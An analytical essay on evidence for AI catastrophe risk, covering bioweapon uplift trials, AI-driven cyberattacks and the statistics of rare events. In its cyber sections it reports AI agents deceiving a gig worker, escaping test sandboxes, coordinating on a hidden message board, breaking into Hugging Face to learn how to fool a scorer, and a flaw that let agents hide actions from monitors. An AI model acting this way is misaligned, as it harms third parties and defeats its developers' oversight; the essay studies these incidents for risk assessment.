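The group with AI did slightly worse on the main question, but the interval is very wide. The true effect could be anything from a cut of three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing this figure.

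The trial was too small because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI, while experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

For the last row of the table, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI raised success about 1.4-fold per task, with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result. Other results also suggest that AI helped. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and that group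 grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

### The gap between paper and laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a far larger effect on written and computer tasks. In the study, 57 beginners worked on questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

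A large ratio is easier to get when the starting score is low. On the virology test in which experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI scored 28%. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them. Many participants must therefore have ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

Critics of written tests can point to the difference between 4.16 and 1.4. The two figures measure different things, and the first does not measure the increase in anyone's ability to make a weapon. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with research and planning, but that most later steps need equipment and practical skill. She adds that if an attack takes seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them is below 1%.

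In the same example, if AI raised the chance of success at only one step from 50% to 70%, a gain of 1.4 times, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. If it did so at all seven steps, the overall chance would rise to about 8%, roughly ten times the original. The Boston trial didn't show gains compounding in this way, but it was too small to rule that out. It also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

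There is also a strong case that the trials lag behind the technology. The models Hong and colleagues tested were at least six months old by publication, and they warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate of what the best models can do. In late 2026, more than a year after its last session, the trial was still the main laboratory evidence about beginners. Brent and McKelvey had already argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that existing models could guide a motivated user to a weapon. They wrote for RAND, whose 2024 report had found no measurable help.

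A later study of the Boston participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, so I am less confident that the 2025 result still holds. But a better chatbot might change little if people failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, since a beginner who gets a correct answer still has to carry it out.

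SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (April 2026) relayed a New York Times account of biosecurity specialists who had received alarming answers from chatbots. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Users in the 2023 exercise with Llama 2 had to know the right question, but if Relman's experience is typical, they no longer do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Reports like these can't settle the disagreement without a comparison group. Relman's expertise also meant that he could recognise which suggestions were sound.

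The largest gap in this research is how much AI helps skilled users. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained more than students, but the trial involved no lab work and used a model from 2023. A trained biologist needs help with fewer steps and can spot bad advice, so results from beginners may understate how much AI helps the people most able to do harm.

Filling that gap will take money and access to unreleased models. Walsh pointed out in 2024 that companies have the access but also an interest in the answer, while independent researchers often lack access. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It only partly avoids this problem, since its funding will include up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as £100 million from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

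## Cyberattacks and AI systems acting without permission

A cyberattack requires only a computer and an internet connection, whereas a biological attack requires a laboratory. Good advice therefore takes a cyberattacker closer to a finished attack, and software that can run commands can carry out the attack itself. Almost no chatbots in 2023 could run commands outside a closed environment. By 2026, AI systems had broken into companies' computer systems, in some cases without being asked.

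### Criminals and spies in the first year

In July 2023 security companies noticed sellers on criminal forums advertising chatbots without safety rules. WormGPT cost roughly €60 to €100 a month and FraudGPT about $200. WormGPT was apparently built on GPT-J, a free model from 2021 that was much weaker than ChatGPT. The security company SlashNext tested it and got a convincing email that posed as a boss demanding an urgent payment. ChatGPT could have written much the same thing for a user who hid the purpose. WormGPT's author closed it in August, blaming the publicity.

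Many criminals were unimpressed by AI. Another security company, Sophos, read four of their forums that autumn. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with roughly 1,000 about cryptocurrencies, and some members suspected that the new chatbots were a scam aimed at other criminals. This fits the misuse records for the period, in which only three entries had a cyberattack as their goal. However, skilled hackers have little reason to discuss their methods on a forum.

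In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that the five state-backed hacking groups mentioned earlier had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate technical papers, fix errors in code and draft phishing messages. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that relied on the language models it monitored. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts and said GPT-4 offered little help beyond what hackers could already get from tools without AI.

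Both companies sell the technology, and neither could detect a group running its own copy of a free model. But state hackers had the skill and motive to exploit anything useful in these models, and the companies caught them doing mostly clerical work.

### GPT-4 on its own

The same model can power a chatbot or an agent. A chatbot shows the model's output to a person, who decides what to do with it. In an agent, software runs some of the output as commands, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the process, sometimes for days. The software may execute a dangerous command within a second, without a person deciding to run it.

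The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 described a test of such an agent. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, gave early versions of the model tasks that a program would need to do to keep itself running, such as setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. The center found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. GPT-4 tricked the gig worker into solving a CAPTCHA during this test, in which a researcher had to operate the web browser for the model.

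The testers did not have the final version of GPT-4, which could handle longer texts, and they could not train the model further for the tasks. The result is therefore good evidence of what GPT-4 could do with the simple software of the time, but weaker evidence of what a determined developer could have got it to do.

Hobbyists soon ran a less careful version of the test in public. Auto-GPT, a free program released at the end of March 2023, ran GPT-4 in a loop with access to the web. Someone used it to create an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to destroy humanity. The agent looked up powerful weapons and posted on Twitter. Users of Auto-GPT often complained that it got stuck repeating the same steps.

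Long tasks are hard for agents because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 32 steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will finish the task about 3% of the time. At 96% per step, it will finish about 27% of the time. A fairly small gain in reliability per step can therefore make an agent much more likely to finish a long task.

The first year's conversations are almost no help in judging the danger of AI systems acting without permission. Even if people sent 165 billion messages, nearly all of them produced text for a person to read. They are evidence of what people do with a chatbot's answers, and a system that acts by itself can cause harm that no number of answers would reveal.

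### Better results in hacking tests

The British government's AI Security Institute has set hacking challenges for AI models since early 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled with them, according to an article reposted by techbargains6 (2026). Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying even the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before its 2026 test.

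One of the institute's later tests simulates an attack on a company's network. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a marked improvement on such simulations. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, according to a summary by the blog AppSec Adventures.

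A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before.

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three successes to six may be luck. Luck does not explain the larger change, from struggling with simple challenges to sometimes finishing the whole simulation.

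The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. Quinn, who called the model "much-hyped", stressed that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems. This caveat is fair, but many real networks are badly defended.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

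By the time of these tests, Anthropic had already reported a real cyberattack that used its model Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had persuaded Claude that the work was to help a security firm test defences. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

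People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, so the percentage understates the hackers' contribution. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so someone had to check its results. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details needed to confirm its account. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has reasons both to play down misuse and to advertise what the model can do.

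Even if we allow generously for all this, the campaign went far beyond the translation and debugging of early 2024, partly because the hackers had connected Claude to tools that could act on other people's computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software weaknesses, and had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

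| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal server |
| 26 May | An agent gains unauthorised internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes the server, and OpenAI's security team opens an inquiry |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, but agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
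| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were involved |

A team at OpenAI had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant these observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

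Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

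Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found a way to cheat, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI later established that the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack didn't improve their results. Some agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, while a few refused.

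The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models. The company was still checking at the time whether customers' data was affected. OpenAI says the agents obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some of it into a public dataset.

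Safety measures also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' filters blocked its requests because the material looked like hacking. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model.

The investigation by METR and Redwood had limits too. OpenAI provided the data, set the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators took no payment. They couldn't question the main model involved, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through the records, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Their remit didn't cover the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The main account of what the agents did is therefore partly independent, but OpenAI is the main source for what went wrong at the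 company.

### Ability, access and numbers

Since the GPT-4 test, the models had become better at the work and gained more access to tools and networks, and far more of them were running at once. The break-in at Hugging Face depended on all three changes.

The agents were skilled enough to find security flaws, including some nobody had known about. An agent built on GPT-4 would probably have stalled long before reaching another company's servers. But a model's behavior also depends on how it is run. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT. It had left those protections off during the July test to measure what the models could do. It also hadn't switched on the monitoring it used elsewhere, which it says would have alerted staff more than a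 day before the break-in.

OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet connection, but they could install software through an internal server that was connected to the internet. Most people who used ChatGPT in 2023 did not give it access to anything it could act on.

The number of agents mattered for two reasons. First, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, so even very unusual behaviour was likely to appear. If one agent in 10,000 would start a secret message board, a test of a single agent would almost certainly miss it, but there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would do it. Second, the behaviour spread to other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They also judged that the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have, partly because some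 agents gave up on their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

This makes it hard to estimate such a danger by testing one conversation at a time, as people effectively did throughout 2023.

### The pauses

In response to the break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

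The second pause became public just after OpenAI had disclosed other incidents involving its agents. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that over the summer the agents had found access keys to a Department of Education service and used them to collect data. They had also taken information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without instructions. All the information was already public. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

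Other developers had similar problems. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they had used and found no easy way for them to get out without its monitors detecting them.

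That assurance calls for caution. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

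By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The public knows the details of only a few of these cases. OpenAI found the rest by searching its own records, so a count based on news reports would have missed them.

### Attacks by criminals in late 2026

While OpenAI was tightening its controls, criminals were deliberately using AI agents to attack companies. On 13 November the FBI warned that they had been using ARTEX, a free tool originally made for security testing, since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill attack many targets at once.

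Google reported the same month that Russian-speaking hackers had automated finding and exploiting software flaws, with French media, entertainment and education websites among the targets. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026) calls this probably the first fully automated cyberattack. "Fully automated" describes the attack itself, since people had built the system and started it. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, nobody had decided to attack anyone.

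At the end of November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, but there was no major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The four-in-five success rate is a poor estimate of how often such attacks work, because organisations are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Italy's response team described agents that broke into many systems within hours. In India, attackers using AI triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

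Investigators cannot always tell whether AI was in control of an attack. Nakanune.ru's *В Positive Technologies заподозрили атаку ИИ‑агентов на российскую компанию* (2026) reports that a Russian security firm suspected AI agents had taken over more than ten machines in a few hours, because the attacker worked and corrected errors so quickly. But the firm could not rule out human involvement.

Most of these attacks relied on old weaknesses such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* paraphrases Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the tools were mostly picking "low-hanging fruit". *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Switzerland's cybersecurity agency as saying that agents "cannot get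 into a system" without a flaw. Human hackers need a flaw too, but agents increase the number of flawed systems an attacker can afford to try. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that one set of attacks reached more than 1,200 websites, with some successful intrusions costing around $50. This figure is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, a small company with little worth stealing can no longer assume that attackers will ignore it.

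National totals don't yet show a surge in serious attacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC dealt with 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. The NCSC had reported 204 the year before. It may have changed how it counts incidents, and the period ended just before September, when it says a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks began.

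### Two readings of the same events

Sceptics see mostly ordinary security failures. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the company's monitoring and governance. Fortune (2026) suggests that the models were just completing a task, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this view, isolating tests better and updating software promptly would prevent most such incidents.

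People who find the incident alarming accept nearly all of those facts. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one we get. The lack of malice is little reassurance if agents will attack a stranger's computers to improve a test score. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including free ones, to reach similar ability soon, and anyone who downloads a free model can remove its safeguards.

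The sceptics are right that the July test was unrepresentative. It combined impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and thousands of agents, which an ordinary customer is unlikely to do by accident. They are less convincing when they treat human error as separate from the danger of the technology. OpenAI failed to contain its agents despite having strong reasons to do so and two months of warning signs. Other operators will also make mistakes, often with less expertise.

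None of these events was a catastrophe, even by California's low threshold. The Hugging Face break-in matches the conduct the law describes, since an AI system carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escaped its developer's control. But nobody has reported a death or injury from it, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. A single cyberattack can do that much damage even without a language model. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, a destructive program released by Russian military hackers in 2017, at about $10 billion.

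## What a year without a catastrophe can and cannot show

Very many people used ChatGPT and AI image generators in 2023, and no catastrophe followed. That record is evidence about the tools of 2023. Using it to argue that AI is safe in general requires two weak assumptions. The first is that a dangerous technology would have caused a catastrophe within a year. The second is that later systems resemble the 2023 tools in the ways that matter, yet nobody who used ChatGPT in 2023 met anything like the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

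### Counting uses without an accident

Surgeons faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when some reported long series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out that such a series does not prove the risk is zero. They recommended a rule from the statistician James Hanley for events that have not happened to any of n patients. When n is more than about 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is 3/n. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can therefore rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

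If each use independently has a probability p of causing the event, the chance that n uses don't cause it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of no event is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

ChatGPT handled at most 165 billion messages in its first year, which puts the bound at about one catastrophe per 55 billion messages. At that rate, the next 165 billion messages would bring three catastrophes on average, and by June 2025 users were sending that many every nine weeks. Twelve times as many messages, or about 25 months' worth at the June 2025 rate, would bring 36 on average. The expected number in the next n uses is three whatever the size of n, because 3/n multiplied by n is always 3. Limiting that number to 0.01 would require a record of 300n uses without a catastrophe.

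Drug trials have the same weakness. Aronson points out in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that a reaction nobody sees among 1,000 patients may still affect up to 0.3% of those who take the drug later. If a million people take it, up to 3,000 could have the reaction.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when later decisions rely on them, and that it is better to include everything known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If someone lists ten kinds of AI catastrophe, gives each the highest rate that fits a year without a catastrophe, and adds the rates up, the total will be ten times the bound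 calculated from the same year for all ten together.

Counting messages is also misleading, because nearly all of them were about things like essays and recipes and could not have led to a disaster however capable the model was. For biological weapons, the relevant number is how many people seriously tried to make one with a chatbot's help. If 100 people tried in 2023 and all failed, the upper bound on the chance of success is 3% per attempt. The real number of attempts may have been much lower, given that RAND's report found only 36 biological attacks in 50 years.

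The messages are also not independent. When X added photo editing to Grok, the risk changed for millions of requests in the same week. If one company decision or one new model can change the risk everywhere at once, it may make more sense to treat the whole year as a single observation. Statisticians often describe rare events with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that they occur independently at a steady average rate. If that rate is three a year, there is a 5% chance of a year without any. One year without a catastrophe therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three a year. Lowering the bound to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

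### How far one year should move a belief

Most people already thought three catastrophes a year was absurd, so they learn nothing from a bound that high. Bayes' theorem is more useful here because it starts from what someone believed before the year began. It multiplies the odds of one hypothesis over another by how many times more likely the year's events were under the first than under the second.

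Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe has a 90% chance under the first hypothesis and a 99.9% chance under the second. After such a year, their belief in the 10% hypothesis should fall from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting views, always with 0.1% a year as the alternative.

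| Yearly chance of catastrophe on the dangerous hypothesis | Belief in it beforehand | After one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 9% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 47% | 26% |
| 1% | 50% | 49.8% | 48% |

A year without a catastrophe is strong evidence against the view that disaster in 2023 was nearly certain, but few people had predicted that. A 10% yearly chance of disaster would be alarming for any technology, but it would take about 28 years without one to bring belief in a risk that high below 5%.

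The 2022 forecasting tournament gives a more realistic comparison. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. If we spread those chances evenly over the years and start by giving the two forecasts equal credit, a 2023 without a catastrophe lowers our confidence in the expert's forecast from 50% to 49.99%.

The year is even weaker evidence for claims about later systems. Suppose a pessimist thinks the tools of 2023 carried a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and those of 2030 will carry 10%, while an optimist thinks the risk will stay at 0.1%. Both gave the same chance of a 2023 without a catastrophe, so that outcome gives no reason to prefer either view. The open letter and the extinction statement were mainly about future systems, so the year was almost no test of them.

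Some disasters also take longer than a year to prepare. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, spent about five years before that attack trying to make biological and chemical weapons. GPT-4 was available for only eight and a half months of the first year. Someone who began a similar project in 2023 with a chatbot's help might not have finished by November, even if the chatbot was very useful.

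### When a few events cause most of the harm

Another approach is to use smaller, typical harms to estimate how bad the rare ones could be. This kind of estimate works well for quantities like height. The tallest 1% of adults account for barely more than 1% of the combined height of all adults, so a hundred people chosen at random give a good idea of the average.

It works badly for quantities with a heavy tail, where a few very large values make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is at least x times the minimum size is 1/x^α. A lower exponent α means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1.1, multiplying the size threshold by ten makes events that reach it only about 12.6 times as rare.

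Suppose the deaths from some kind of accident follow that distribution and every accident kills at least ten people. Half of the accidents would kill fewer than 19, but the average would be 110. The worst fraction q of accidents accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of expected deaths, so the worst 1% would cause about 66% of them. A year with 20 accidents would have an 82% chance of including none from that worst 1%. An average calculated only from years without one would be about 38 deaths per accident, roughly a third of the true average.

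Nobody knows whether harms from AI follow this pattern, and the result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 2, the worst 1% of accidents would cause only 10% of the deaths. The type of harm probably matters too. The damage from a fake nude mostly falls on the person pictured, so the cases on record are a fair guide to the next one. A cyberattack can spread to every computer with the same flaw, as NotPetya did, so typical attacks are little help in estimating the largest. The first year's records are therefore more useful for estimating dispersed harm than tail risk, even where they contain many cases.

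### Black swans and a chicken

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024), a law-review article that opens with the release of ChatGPT, argues that lawmakers neglect large and unexpected harms from AI. The writer Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for an event that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to, that has an extreme impact, and that people find easy to explain afterwards.

Kolt expects such events mainly because the abilities of AI models are hard to predict. Larger models have done things that smaller ones could not, and in one experiment a model went from failing completely at mathematical questions to answering them almost perfectly just because it was trained for longer. Developers also see only the abilities they test for, so a model may be capable of more than they know. Kolt wants regulators to try several unrelated safeguards, so that one failure doesn't defeat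 them all, and to give worst cases more weight when comparing costs and benefits.

New abilities are unpredictable, which is a good reason to doubt that later systems will resemble earlier ones, but the "black swan" label is less helpful. Many of the disasters people feared in 2023 were not black swans in Taleb's sense, because hundreds of experts had described them in advance. Kolt notes in a footnote that Taleb himself rejects the label for the COVID-19 pandemic. And if nothing in the past points to an event, we can't use the past to estimate how likely it is. The idea of a black swan is therefore a reason not to trust a clean record, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on precautions.

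Kolt's first example is also modest. Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT within days of its release because too many were wrong and volunteers couldn't check them all. Kolt calls this a canary in a coal mine. It was an early sign that unreliable text would become widespread, but it gave little reason to expect a power grid failure.

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell gave a simpler example of how a clean record can mislead. A farmer feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken has the most evidence of its safety on the morning it dies. After 100 feedings, Hanley's rule would put its daily risk at no more than 3%. The arithmetic is right, but the rule assumes that the risk is the same every day, and the farmer is waiting for the chicken to grow. The chicken would have to learn why the farmer feeds it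 to correct the mistake, because even ten times as many feedings would not reveal it.

Whether we should expect the years after 2023 to be free of catastrophe too depends on why 2023 was. If the models were too weak to help anyone cause a disaster, 2023 becomes less reassuring as they improve. If the reason is that hardly anyone wants to kill on a large scale, the reassurance should last longer, because better models don't make more people want to kill. Safeguards probably explain less, since the students at MIT got around them within an hour.

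Both main explanations for the absence of a catastrophe have support. The models of 2023 gave little or no measurable help with planning a biological attack, and such attacks were already very rare. For cyberattacks, the weakness of the models was clearly part of the reason. Later systems no longer have that weakness, so in this respect they no longer resemble the tools of 2023. Few people want to carry out a biological attack, and that still offers some protection. It would offer less if AI allowed beginners to do what once took an expert, because more of those few people would then be able to carry one out.

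### The anthropic shadow

Another objection applies only to extinction. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so every observer finds a past without one, however dangerous the world is. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the historical record therefore makes such events look rarer than they are. They mainly discuss natural hazards such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions.

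Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Among 20 planets like ours, ten would have an eruption, and people would survive on one of those. People would also remain on the ten planets without an eruption, so only one of the 11 planets with people would have an eruption in its record. The recorded rate would be 1 in 11, while the true rate is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows as the event gets deadlier, and they conclude that the historical rate deserves no confidence for an event that nobody survives.

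Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. The calculation starts from a known eruption rate and works out what survivors will probably see. An observer has to infer an unknown rate from the record, and also knows that life has survived for so long, which is much more likely if eruptions are rare.

Suppose the inhabitants of a planet have survived 11 periods with one eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The table shows how strongly each fact favours one answer over the other, assuming the same 10% chance of surviving an eruption.

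| Evidence | What it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | about 280 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was only one eruption | 1 in 2 | about 4 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 1 in 11 | about 72 to 1 |

Getting one head in 11 tosses of a coin of unknown bias would give the same 72-to-1 evidence. The chance of dying in an eruption no longer affects the calculation, so the record needs no adjustment for it. According to Thomas, people who argue for an anthropic shadow focus on the evidence in the second row and neglect the evidence in the first.

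Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have survived any fatal eruption here. She and the human have essentially the same evidence about Earth, so they should reach the same estimate, even though only she could have lived to see such an eruption. Thomas admits that one step is controversial, because philosophers disagree about what a person can infer simply from existing, or from being one person and not another. But he seems right on the central point that evidence still counts even when the person who has it could not have had different evidence.

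The dispute makes little difference to what 2023 can show. An event that killed 51 people could count as a catastrophe under California's law, and about eight billion people would survive to observe it. Even a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave 90% of the observers, and if we extend the 2010 formula to cover individual survivors, the correction would be at most 11%. For extinction, Thomas's reply restores the value of a long survival record as evidence, but one year is a short record. He discusses a calculation in which 200,000 years of human survival favour an extinction risk of one in 100 million a year over a risk of seven in 100,000 by about a million to one. One year without extinction favours a risk of 0.1% over one of 10% by 1.11 to one.

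### Learning from near misses

Nuclear engineers estimate how often reactors will melt down by studying precursors, events that would have led to severe damage if a few more things had gone wrong. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so a year without near misses can be better evidence of safety than a year without disasters. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 60% chance of producing a serious near miss in a given year and a safe one has a 10% chance. If we initially think a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, a year without a serious near miss would lower the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to about 31%, provided that someone was looking for near misses.

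In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for accident precursors. A committee recommended the approach in 1978, and the NRC set up its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the programme works.

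Power companies must report certain faults and shutdowns. Reviewers first discard about 85% of the reports because the events described could not have come close to damaging a reactor's core. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant that contains the possible sequences of failures leading to core damage. They mark whatever actually failed as failed, then calculate the chance that the remaining safety systems would have failed too. If equipment broke without shutting down the reactor, they calculate how much the risk rose while that equipment was out of order. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

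The method estimates how likely a near miss was to become an accident. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many of its safety systems, but workers improvised and the core was not damaged. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the NRC later estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment. A count of meltdowns would leave out the 1975 fire. If a country has ten events in a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of core damage, and none of them damages a core, it has had no meltdowns, but the expected number of core-damage accidents was 0.01.

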